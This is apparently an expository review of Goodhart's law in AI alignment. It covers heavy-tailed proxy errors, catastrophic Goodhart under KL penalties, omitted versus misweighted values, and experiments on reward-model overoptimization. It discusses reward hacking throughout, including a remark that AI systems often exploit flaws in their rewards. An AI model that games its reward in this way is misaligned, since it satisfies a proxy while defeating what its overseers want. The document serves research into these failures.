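Two proxies can have the same root-mean-square error in familiar situations and give opposite results once an AI searches hard for high scores. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is *light-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a given size falls at least as fast as some exponential as that size grows, which is true of the normal distribution (the bell curve). It is *heavy-tailed* if the chance falls more slowly than any exponential, as under a power law, where doubling the size might always divide the chance by eight.

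The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled). Both have a standard deviation of 1.

| How rare the error is | Size if errors are normal | Size if errors are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 12.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 60 |

The heavy-tailed proxy has a mean absolute error of 0.64, against 0.80 for the proxy with normal errors, so a developer who compared them on that measure would prefer it. But suppose that true utility is also normal with a standard deviation of 1 and independent of the errors, and that an AI picks from the top-scoring millionth of outcomes. Its choice is then on average 3.5 standard deviations better than a typical outcome if the errors are normal, but only about 0.05 better if they are heavy-tailed.

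*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, explains why. Suppose an outcome's score is the sum of its utility and an error, and that the score is 6. If both are normally distributed, a utility of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a utility of 0 with an error of 6, so a high score usually comes at least partly from utility. If both instead have tails that shrink like e^(−√x), the second combination is nearly three times as likely as the first. A high score then comes almost entirely from utility or almost entirely from error, and if error has the heavier tail, it is almost always error.

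### Selecting the top few percent

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the model

measure = goal + error

where the goal is true utility and the measure is the proxy. In all but one of their theorems, the error is statistically independent of true utility, so knowing how good an option is tells you nothing about how badly the proxy misjudges it. They keep only the options with the highest proxy scores and ask whether the scores still track true utility within that group. If the correlation falls to zero as selection gets stricter, they call it *weak* Goodhart. If it turns negative, so that higher scores go with worse options, they call it *strong*. In the *infinite* form, true utility falls without limit.

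The tail of the error determines which form occurs. Suppose true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, stricter selection raises average true utility to 0.9, where it stays. With a power-law error, average true utility first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to 0.5, the average without selection.

The correlation turns negative because, under a power law, the higher the threshold an error must exceed, the further it exceeds it on average. Suppose the density of errors falls with the fourth power of their size. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 1 to score above 2, and the expected score of those that do is 2.5. A worthless option needs an error of at least 2, and the expected score is then 3. Few worthless options score above 2, but those that do tend to score higher than the good ones.

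El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for when to stop. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true utility before selection, it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of the options than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

This quantity is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true utility. By their figures, the smallest top fraction that can be selected safely is 49% at a correlation of 0.9 (the formula gives 48%) and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

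These figures depend on strong assumptions. The rule comes from the case where true utility is bounded and evenly spread and the error is independent and follows a power law. It ignores constants that depend on the exact shape of the error. The theorem behind it concerns very small errors, and a correlation of 0.9 hardly implies errors that small. With normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider selection essentially safe down to a fraction of about e^(−1/(2s²)), where s is the same ratio of standard deviations. For a correlation of 0.99, that is about two in 100 billion, compared with 14% under the power-law rule.

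The tail of true utility matters too. If utility and error both follow power laws and utility has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, so harder selection makes the proxy more reliable. Even when the error has the heavier tail, it may dominate only under very strong selection. In one of their examples, the rule would advise stopping at the top 1 in 256, but the strong effect appears only around the top 1 in 4 million.

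### How a tiny KL divergence can hide a huge score

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that score well with a reward model fitted to people's judgments. To keep the trained model close to the original, they usually subtract a penalty based on the *KL divergence*:

KL = average of ln(π(x)/D(x)), with x drawn from π

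Here D is the original model's distribution of answers and π is the trained model's. Coverage averages the same ratio without the logarithm. The logarithm shrinks extreme ratios, so they add much less to the KL divergence than to coverage. Kwa and colleagues prove that this lets some policy have an average proxy score as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like, for any heavy-tailed distribution of proxy scores with a finite mean.

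The construction is simple. Choose a very high score t and a constant c, and raise the chance of scoring above t to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. The average score then rises by roughly c or more, because a probability of c/t multiplies scores larger than t. Suppose scores start at 1 and originally exceed t with probability 1/t³. With c set to 10, the results are:

| Score t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Coverage |
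|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | about 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | about 15 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The gain stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. A chi-squared penalty would catch these policies because coverage rises. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the chance of exceeding 100 to one in ten would require a KL divergence of about 500.

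True utility does not share in the gain if it is light-tailed under the original model. As the KL divergence approaches zero, average true utility can then be no higher than the original model's in the limit, however high the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, meaning that all the optimization has achieved nothing. (The name suggests something worse than the theorem says. If the original model is harmless, so is a model that is no better.)

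A policy of this kind would also be hard to recognize from its behavior, since it acts like the original model nearly all the time. In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier version of the argument, a commenter pointed out that training would normally have to produce some of the extreme answers, and that anyone monitoring the rewards could easily spot them. Kwa accepted this as a fair criticism, but he was more worried about future training methods that might optimize for situations the model never meets in training, or might be too opaque for people to inspect.

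The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the proxy score and the KL divergence would both grow as training continues, in which case true utility might grow too.

However, they also prove that if error and true utility are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed. Each further unit of error eventually becomes so improbable that part of any higher score has to come from real improvements. Error may still account for a large share of the score, but it no longer stops true utility from rising.

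### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model did too. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, because one plot contained an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The generated text is the more relevant test, because training doesn't start from a model that outputs random tokens.

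Ordinary samples contain few extreme cases, so the researchers also used an optimization method to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best ones scored only a few points above normal text and were extremely improbable. A chat model that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original, but its average score would rise by only about 0.026. Keeping the best of roughly every 600,000 ordinary outputs gives the same divergence and would raise the score far more. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous scores at low divergence that the theorem requires, although it covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

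The researchers measured scores, not errors. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, because a huge overestimate would normally produce a huge score. But the researchers had no measure of true utility to subtract from the scores, so they could not check this directly or test whether the errors were independent of true utility.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To see what heavy tails would do, they made some artificially. They trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on a small reward model's scores, after raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. A stronger reward model monitored the results. Under a KL penalty, the proxy score generally kept rising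 as the model moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under penalties based on Rényi divergence, which respond more strongly to large probability ratios, the stronger model's score typically rose and then leveled off. (Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of coverage.)

Raising scores to a power in this way doesn't change how answers rank, so best-of-N would have picked the same answers whatever the power. The heavy tails mattered because this kind of training uses the size of each score as well as its rank, so a few very large rewards can dominate what the model learns.

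Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to search for weaknesses in one reward model. Under the KL penalty, this strong search produced scores with a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. So ordinary scores being roughly normal is limited evidence about the scores a strong optimizer would find.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the upper tail of reward scores separately for 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But its scores have a fixed maximum, and a tail counts as heavy when many answers score close to that maximum. This is almost the opposite of the heavy tails in the theorems, where a few answers have enormous scores, so the result does not show that ordinary reward models have tails of that kind.

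### When the error depends on how good the outcome is

Independence limits how much harm selection can do. Among outcomes that the proxy overrates by a given amount, requiring a high proxy score is the same as requiring high true utility, so selection cannot lower their average true utility. This holds for every size of error, so selecting on the proxy never gives a worse expected result than picking at random from the reference distribution, although it can do worse than milder selection.

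How reassuring this is depends on the reference distribution. If it consists of a well-behaved model's ordinary answers, the worst case is wasted effort. If it consists of arbitrary arrangements of matter, a random pick would already produce the worthless future that pessimists fear.

In practice, the error is unlikely to be independent of how good a plan is. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, so very good and very bad plans would both have larger errors. Some excellent work, such as a formal proof, might instead be unusually easy to check. A proxy that omits something people value can also make large errors on the outcomes that lack it.

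Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence. In the first, true utility and error are jointly normal, each with a mean of zero. Let a be the variance of true utility, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if the proxy tends to overrate better outcomes. If a is larger than b and the AI selects outcomes with proxy scores above a high threshold m, then

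expected true utility ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If true utility has variance 1, error has variance 0.25, and the two have no covariance, expected true utility is 0.8 of the threshold. A covariance of 0.25 lowers this to 0.71, because error makes up more of each high score. A covariance of −0.25 raises it to 1, because the proxy tends to underrate good outcomes, so an outcome has to be better to reach the threshold. In all three cases, expected true utility keeps growing as selection gets stricter.

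The condition that a is larger than b matters. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so harder selection lowers true utility without limit even though both tails are light. But such a proxy would be negatively correlated with true utility even before selection, so a developer could discover the problem by testing typical outcomes. Under any joint normal distribution, tests of typical outcomes show whether selection will help at the extremes.

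Majka and El-Mhamdi call the favorable case *benign*. The correlation between proxy and true utility among the selected outcomes falls to zero, yet true utility still grows without limit. They also redefine some of the earlier terms, so the same word can mean different things in the two papers:

| Term | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | not used | correlation falls to zero, but true utility approaches its maximum |
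| Weak | correlation falls to zero | true utility stays below its maximum |
| Strong | correlation turns negative | true utility falls to its minimum |
| Infinite | true utility falls without limit | not used |

Their second case is much worse. True utility follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. The error follows a power law overall, but it tends to be largest for the least valuable outcomes. As the threshold m rises, expected true utility approaches

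(η/m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and b now stands for the power with which the density of errors falls. With η at 1 and a threshold of 10, expected true utility is about 0.01 if b is 3 and about 0.001 if b is 4. Selection has made the outcome a hundred or a thousand times worse than a random pick. The decline is also faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect if the thickness of the tail were all that mattered. In this example a lighter tail ties very large errors even more closely to nearly worthless outcomes.

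El-Mhamdi and Hoang's infinite form also relies on the error depending on true utility. They construct a proxy whose error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true utility. Only the tail of the error differs. It falls as a power law, and the exponent drops from 5 for the best outcomes toward 4 for the worst. That small difference is enough for stricter selection to drive expected true utility to minus infinity. A developer who compared the error's mean and variance for good and bad outcomes would find no difference.

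Even an unbiased error with light tails can spoil the result of optimizing a proxy. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about every outcome more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the rest its error has a standard deviation of 2. An AI that looks for a score above 10 will almost always find a mediocre outcome with a large error, because outcomes that really are that good are much rarer. If the proxy were equally inaccurate about excellent outcomes, the true utility of what the AI finds would grow without limit as the required score rose. In this example, making the proxy more accurate only for outcomes far from the average makes the result of optimizing it worse.

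These dependent cases are all constructed examples, and none shows how learned errors are distributed. They do show that a tail estimate alone is not enough to determine whether optimization is safe, because that also depends on which outcomes have the largest errors.

### Do bounded values have tails?

A model that reads a limited amount of text has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Many people would also put an upper limit on how good a future can be. A critic might therefore object that heavy tails are irrelevant to real systems. Kwa and colleagues accept that bounded scores are not strictly heavy-tailed, but they count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes on large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well over its actual range.

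If scores have a narrow range, a tiny KL divergence can't produce a large gain in the average score. For scores from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.02 then permits a gain of at most 0.1, compared with a gain of about 15 at the same divergence in the heavy-tailed example.

It offers much less protection against a thorough search, as the example with a million options showed. If the best thousand plans differ in true utility by 0.01, an overestimate of 0.05 can decide which plan the AI chooses, and could lead it to choose one somewhat worse than all of them. The overestimate has to be close to 1 for the AI to choose a worthless plan over a nearly perfect one.

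*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point where the goal is the probability that a person would find an answer acceptable, which cannot have a heavy tail. The reward is a weighted mixture of this probability and a spurious component, and the effect of training depends on how that component varies with true acceptability. In a two-point example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had looked predictive.

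Developers can also bound the reward by clipping extreme values, and Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But they warn that clipping can introduce a new error when true utility has extreme values. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### From reward models to an AI's values

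The measurements so far are of networks that score short pieces of text. An AI's learned values would have to score plans and their consequences, and there is reason to expect heavier tails in those scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes heavy-tailed rewards as much more likely in open-ended environments, especially where rewards depend on real-world outcomes. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed.

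El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings as another source. In a small simulation, they compared 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm using a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape a user's tastes. The measure's correlation with true user satisfaction was 0.8, but the version that ranked highest on it had a true score of 986, while the best version scored 56,539. The errors appeared to be heavy-tailed, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling evidence about practice.

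In the discussion of his essay, Kwa said he expects errors to have heavier tails than true utility by default. He noted that Goodhart's law is common in the real world and that AI systems often reach very high scores by exploiting flaws in their rewards. He thought this might change if the reward model were as capable as the AI it was training and people kept updating it with new data. He also does not expect errors to be independent of true utility, so he thinks the result would mostly depend on how good the most overrated outcomes are.

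Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that training never exactly achieves its objective and that no objective exactly captures what its developers want. They regard strong Goodhart as plausibly the default under heavy optimization, because the resulting errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. They also say that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI.

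Their claim about the breaking point is well supported, since ordinary tests can easily miss errors that occur once in a million cases. Their claim about the default is weaker, because jointly normal errors give good results over a wide range of covariances, and a heavy-tailed error can be harmless if true utility has an even heavier tail. Showing that the bad cases are the default would require evidence about which errors training produces, and none of these papers measures the errors in an AI's values.

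## Leaving a value out versus weighting it slightly wrongly

Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom, which lacks one human value altogether. Grace and other critics instead expect an AI that learns from a lot of human data to have every human value but weight some of them slightly wrongly. If leaving out a value is disastrous and weighting one slightly wrongly is not, much of the dispute depends on which mistake training produces.

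### What happens to a value the proxy ignores

The standard theorem about omitted values comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which describes the world by a list of features that people value. True utility rises with every feature, each feature has a lowest possible level, and a resource limit stops the AI from raising them all at once. The AI's proxy for true utility rises with some of the features and doesn't depend on the rest.

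They prove that if the AI settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible level. If one were not, the AI could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score and spend the freed resources on a feature that does count. That would raise the score, so the state could not have been a maximum.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting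 point. The same happens with every other pair of features.

If no feature can fall below zero, the best arrangement gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality gives those two 7.07 each and the other two nothing, for a total of 14.1. Ignoring half of what people value therefore reduces the total by 29%, which is a serious loss but far from a total one.

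Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the ignored features to their minimum may not be a mistake, since those features might not be worth the resources. To infer harm, they add a condition called *compactness*, which requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and are at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or makes the world worse than that level. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy will take true utility below any given level, provided that an ignored feature can fall far enough.

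### Happiness and beauty

That proviso is important, as the philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows with a small example. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The resources needed for each feature double with every unit added. The best state splits the total of 20 equally, so 2^x and 2^y are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and true utility is 6.64. An AI that counts only happiness reduces beauty to zero. Since 2^0 is 1, this leaves 19 for happiness, so happiness and true utility are both about 4.25, which is 36% below the best utility.

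Whether the AI has made things worse depends on the starting levels of happiness and beauty. If both were 3, utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If both were 2, it has risen from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so Neth considers it too weak to explain when optimizing a proxy does harm. In the second case, people are better off only because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, the AI would reduce it to that level, raise happiness slightly to 4.32, and leave the world with a utility of about −5.7.

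Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. For example, an S-shaped curve can map x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how states rank. The AI would make the same choice and people would have the same reason to regret it, but compactness would no longer hold.

He proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum.
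- *Actual Balance*: some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's.

Given the theorem about ignored features, Minimal Balance implies that the AI will miss the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it will end up in a state worse than the present one. The happiness-and-beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, but Actual Balance only if happiness and beauty both start at 3. Both conditions allow trade-offs. For example, a university department that rewards the number of papers might gain from publishing many more papers of slightly less significance. Actual Balance requires only that no number of papers could make up for the least possible significance.

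Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss*, which is the same as regret, is the true utility of the best state minus that of the state the proxy selects. In the example it is about 2.4. It is also the most utility it would be worth giving up to find the true utility function and use it in place of the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* uses the current state instead of the best one, so it is 1.75 if the world starts at 3 and 3, and −0.25 if it starts at 2 and 2.

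Both conditions are easier to accept than compactness, but they support a weaker conclusion. The fragility thesis requires a loss of nearly everything, while these conditions imply only that some loss will eventually occur, without indicating its size or timing.

### Weighting happiness too heavily

Now suppose that the proxy includes beauty but gives happiness 20% too much weight, so the AI maximizes 1.2x + y under the same resource limit. At the maximum, a little more spending must add equally to the score whichever feature it goes to. This happens when 2^x is 1.2 times 2^y, so 2^x is about 10.9 and 2^y about 9.1. True utility is 6.63, a loss of only 0.2%. Larger errors give these results:

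| Weight on happiness (beauty has 1) | Happiness | Beauty | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 3.45 | 3.18 | 6.63 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 24% |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 36% |

Small weighting errors do little damage because true utility is nearly flat around its peak, as in Wentworth's curvature model. The proxy has to overweight happiness 19-fold before the AI gives up beauty entirely. The gap between the two mistakes is even larger if beauty can fall to −10. Ignoring beauty then produces a utility of −5.7, while overweighting happiness by 20% still produces 6.63. The proxy would have to give happiness a weight of more than 20,000 to do as much damage as leaving beauty out. Grace's distinction between the two kinds of mistake therefore holds by a huge margin in this example.

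A theorem by Cross and colleagues may seem to contradict this. They study *tradeoff proxies*, which increase with everything people value but may trade one thing for another at the wrong rate. An AI that maximizes such a proxy ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nothing people value can increase unless something else they value decreases. But every point on the frontier, including the one people like least, maximizes some tradeoff proxy. In their example, an AI buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its proxy increases with both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, yet the AI may still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

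The theorem is compatible with the table because it doesn't limit how wrong the exchange rate can be. The worst point on the happiness-and-beauty frontier has a value of 4.25. Some tradeoff proxies lead there, but a weighted sum does so only if its exchange rate is wrong by a factor of 19. The frontier also doesn't usually contain the worst state of all. Cross and colleagues show that it does so only when the set of feasible states has an unusual shape, such as a tilted rhombus.

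### When a 1% error costs 29%

Slightly wrong weights are not always harmless, however. Suppose that the resource limit is x + y ≤ 10, so that a unit of happiness always costs the same, and that true utility is √x + √y, so that people gain less from each further unit. The best state has 5 of each and is worth 4.47. Now let the AI maximize

1.01x + y

Every unit it moves from beauty to happiness raises the score by 0.01, so it moves all of them. True utility is then √10, or 3.16. The loss is 29%, the same as if the proxy had ignored beauty.

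The damage comes mainly from the proxy giving the tenth unit of happiness the same value as the first. All divisions of the resources then score nearly the same, so the slightest difference in weights decides the outcome. A proxy of 1.01√x + √y has the same 1% error in its weights but loses only about 0.001%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra cost. Sensitivity can fall as a feature grows because people care less about having more of it, or because more of it becomes harder to produce. In Neth's example, costs rise steeply, and because those costs are part of the world, the AI faces them whatever its proxy is. In the square-root example, only people's preferences favor a balance, so an AI whose proxy lacks that information has no reason to stop at one.

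*When Goodharting is optimal* similarly argues that people fear such results because they implicitly know something important about the reward that they have not managed to include. If true utility were x + y, putting everything into happiness would lose nothing. But people gain less and less from each additional unit, and the linear proxy leaves that out.

This mistake gets worse as the number of values grows. Suppose there are n features, each worth the square root of the resources it receives. Dividing a fixed budget equally yields √n times as much utility as putting it all into one feature. An AI that maximizes a linear proxy with slightly unequal weights puts it all into one, so it achieves 10% of the possible value if there are a hundred features and 1% if there are ten thousand. This is close to the "almost nothing" of the fragility thesis, even though the proxy includes every value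 and gets every weight nearly right. If the proxy instead has the right square roots but omits one of the hundred features, only 0.5% of the value is lost, because the AI divides the freed resources among the other 99.

Losing a single value is ruinous only if its absence is terrible in itself or the other values depend on it. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future could be, explores the second possibility, suggesting that the value of a future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. On this view, a future full of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. Yudkowsky's boredom example also makes most sense if variety multiplies the worth of everything else.

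The next table compares the losses when true utility is a sum and when it is a product, with the same limit of x + y ≤ 10. (To overweight x in the product, the proxy raises it to the power 1.2.)

| True utility | Proxy ignores y | Right form, but x gets 20% too much weight | Proxy is 1.01x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | 29% | 0.4% | 29% |
| x × y | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |

Grace's view that slightly wrong values do little harm fits the middle column, whichever way values combine. But it requires the AI to learn roughly the right form as well as roughly the right weights. Neural networks can represent curved functions, so they don't have to learn a linear one, though the training data may not show the curve.

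### Mistakes that typical data cannot reveal

In the square-root example, suppose people have always given happiness between 4 and 6 of the 10 units, and beauty the rest. With a suitable choice of scale, the linear proxy is then within 0.025 of true utility in every case anyone has seen, an error of about half a percent. But the AI selects the outcome where happiness gets all 10 units, and there the error is 1.3.

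A proxy can also leave out a value and still show no error on typical situations. Suppose that every situation in the training data contains equal amounts of happiness (x) and beauty (y), perhaps because people enjoy living in beautiful places. A proxy of 2x then equals x + y in all of them, so its error is zero even though it ignores beauty. Under Neth's resource limit, an AI that maximizes this proxy will still choose 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which the proxy scores at 8.5. The reference distribution contains no such state, so no finite coverage number applies, and testing more ordinary situations would never reveal the problem.

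Neth points out that the theorem about ignored features covers proxies of this kind, because its proof requires only that the proxy rise with the features it includes. The theorem therefore applies when people choose a proxy for its correlation with what they want, as in the work of Laidlaw and colleagues. It also helps explain why the correlation disappears, since the AI takes resources away from the feature that the proxy ignores.

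The theorem assumes that the AI can vary every feature freely within the resource limit. In practice, many things people value are hard to change separately. Better health tends to make people happier and more independent, and an AI of modest ability might find no way to raise nine valued things while sacrificing a tenth. An accurate enough proxy could then be safe for that AI to optimize. But a more capable AI would find more ways to increase some of these things at the expense of others, so the same proxy might not be safe for it.

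Data in which the features come apart even slightly can also help a great deal. Suppose that beauty usually differs from happiness by about 0.1, and that people's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer fits a weighted sum of the two features to n scored situations, the standard error of the weight on beauty (the typical size of the mistake) is about

1/(0.1 × √n)

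With 100 situations, the error in the estimated weight is 1, as large as the true weight, so the data can hardly distinguish a proxy that includes beauty from one that ignores it. With 10,000 situations, the error is 0.1, which is small enough for the data to show that beauty matters. The proxy might still give happiness a weight of 1.1 and beauty a weight of 0.9, but under Neth's resource limit this would lose only 0.2%.

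This calculation supports the critics, since developers can train on far more than 10,000 examples. But it applies only if the developer has chosen the right form for the proxy and the people giving the scores notice when beauty is missing. If the two features always vary together in the data, no number of examples will help.

### How much would learned values leave out?

Grace thinks that even people writing down values by hand could do much better than the fragility examples suggest. *But exactly how complex and fragile* imagines a hundred people spending a hundred years on a detailed description, instead of one writer spending an hour imagining the mistakes of somebody who spent no time on it. Learning from data should do better still, since predicting what people write requires a lot of information about what they value.

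This argument is convincing about what a model knows, but an AI may optimize something narrower. The designers of the recommender system knew that community well-being mattered, but left it out because they couldn't measure it. A company that trains an agent on sales or on the number of tests its code passes might also leave out values it can't measure, even if the underlying model knows a lot about ethics. Learned rewards can also include things that people don't value, like the spurious component in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*.

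Human data may also omit something because people have overlooked it. Forethought notes that earlier societies accepted slavery and the subjugation of women, and that the wrong often wasn't obvious even to the victims. An AI that learned its values from the writing of such a society might have copied the omission. Forethought thinks people today are making errors of comparable size, and gives the treatment of farmed animals as an example.

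Other gaps might appear only in a future very different from the present. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's well-being consists in good experiences, in getting what one wants, or also in goods such as knowledge and friendship. These views have similar practical implications today, because money, education and health usually make people better off on all of them. Data about ordinary lives can't settle which view is right, but a civilization that could design new kinds of beings might have to choose between them. It could fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel permanent bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. If only experience matters, that future might be close to ideal, but if knowledge and friendship matter too, it may be nearly worthless.

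People would face this uncertainty even without AI, so a critic could fairly say that it isn't a special failure of learned values. By Grace's standard, an AI only has to do about as well as other people would. But that reply makes the critics' conclusion more modest. Broad human data probably keeps an AI from leaving out values that people recognize and write about, but it protects much less against leaving out values that people also overlook.

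If the proxy still leaves something out, one remedy is to stop the AI from changing whatever the proxy ignores. Suppose that happiness and beauty both start at 2 in Neth's example, and that the AI must keep beauty at 2. It can then raise happiness to 4, since 2⁴ + 2² = 20, for a true utility of 6. That is much better than the 4.25 it would reach without the restriction, and close to the maximum of 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under such a restriction, any increase in a suitable proxy also increases true utility. They concede that it is hard to protect a large set of features that nobody has listed.

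They also consider letting people replace the proxy as the world changes. If the proxy always contains the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the AI holds everything else constant, the world moves toward the best feasible state. Neth objects that to know which features to include, people would have to be able to measure every feature and true utility, and they use proxies because they can't.

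## What happened when learned reward models were optimized

Because nobody can compare a proxy with human values outcome by outcome, researchers choose one reward function to stand in for true utility, optimize a different one, and track both scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and most later work starts from it.

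### A large reward model in place of the truth

At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. Then they optimized language models against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

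The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score follows

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α controls the early improvement and β the later decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The other curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

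Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

Some of this encourages the critics. Gao and colleagues expected two proxies that predicted held-out comparisons equally well to hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and the amount of data behind them. They found weak evidence that this was so, which means that a measure of closeness on typical situations had some predictive power. A bigger optimizer wasn't more dangerous either. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.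 (They tried only these two sizes.)

The fall in the gold score fits the pessimists' account better. Independent, normally distributed noise would slow the score's rise but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

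In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the same divergence can correspond to quite different amounts of optimization.

### What later experiments added

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each proxy. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which is very slow. For the smallest proxy that formula explained 99% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. (A plain log M did almost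 as well.)

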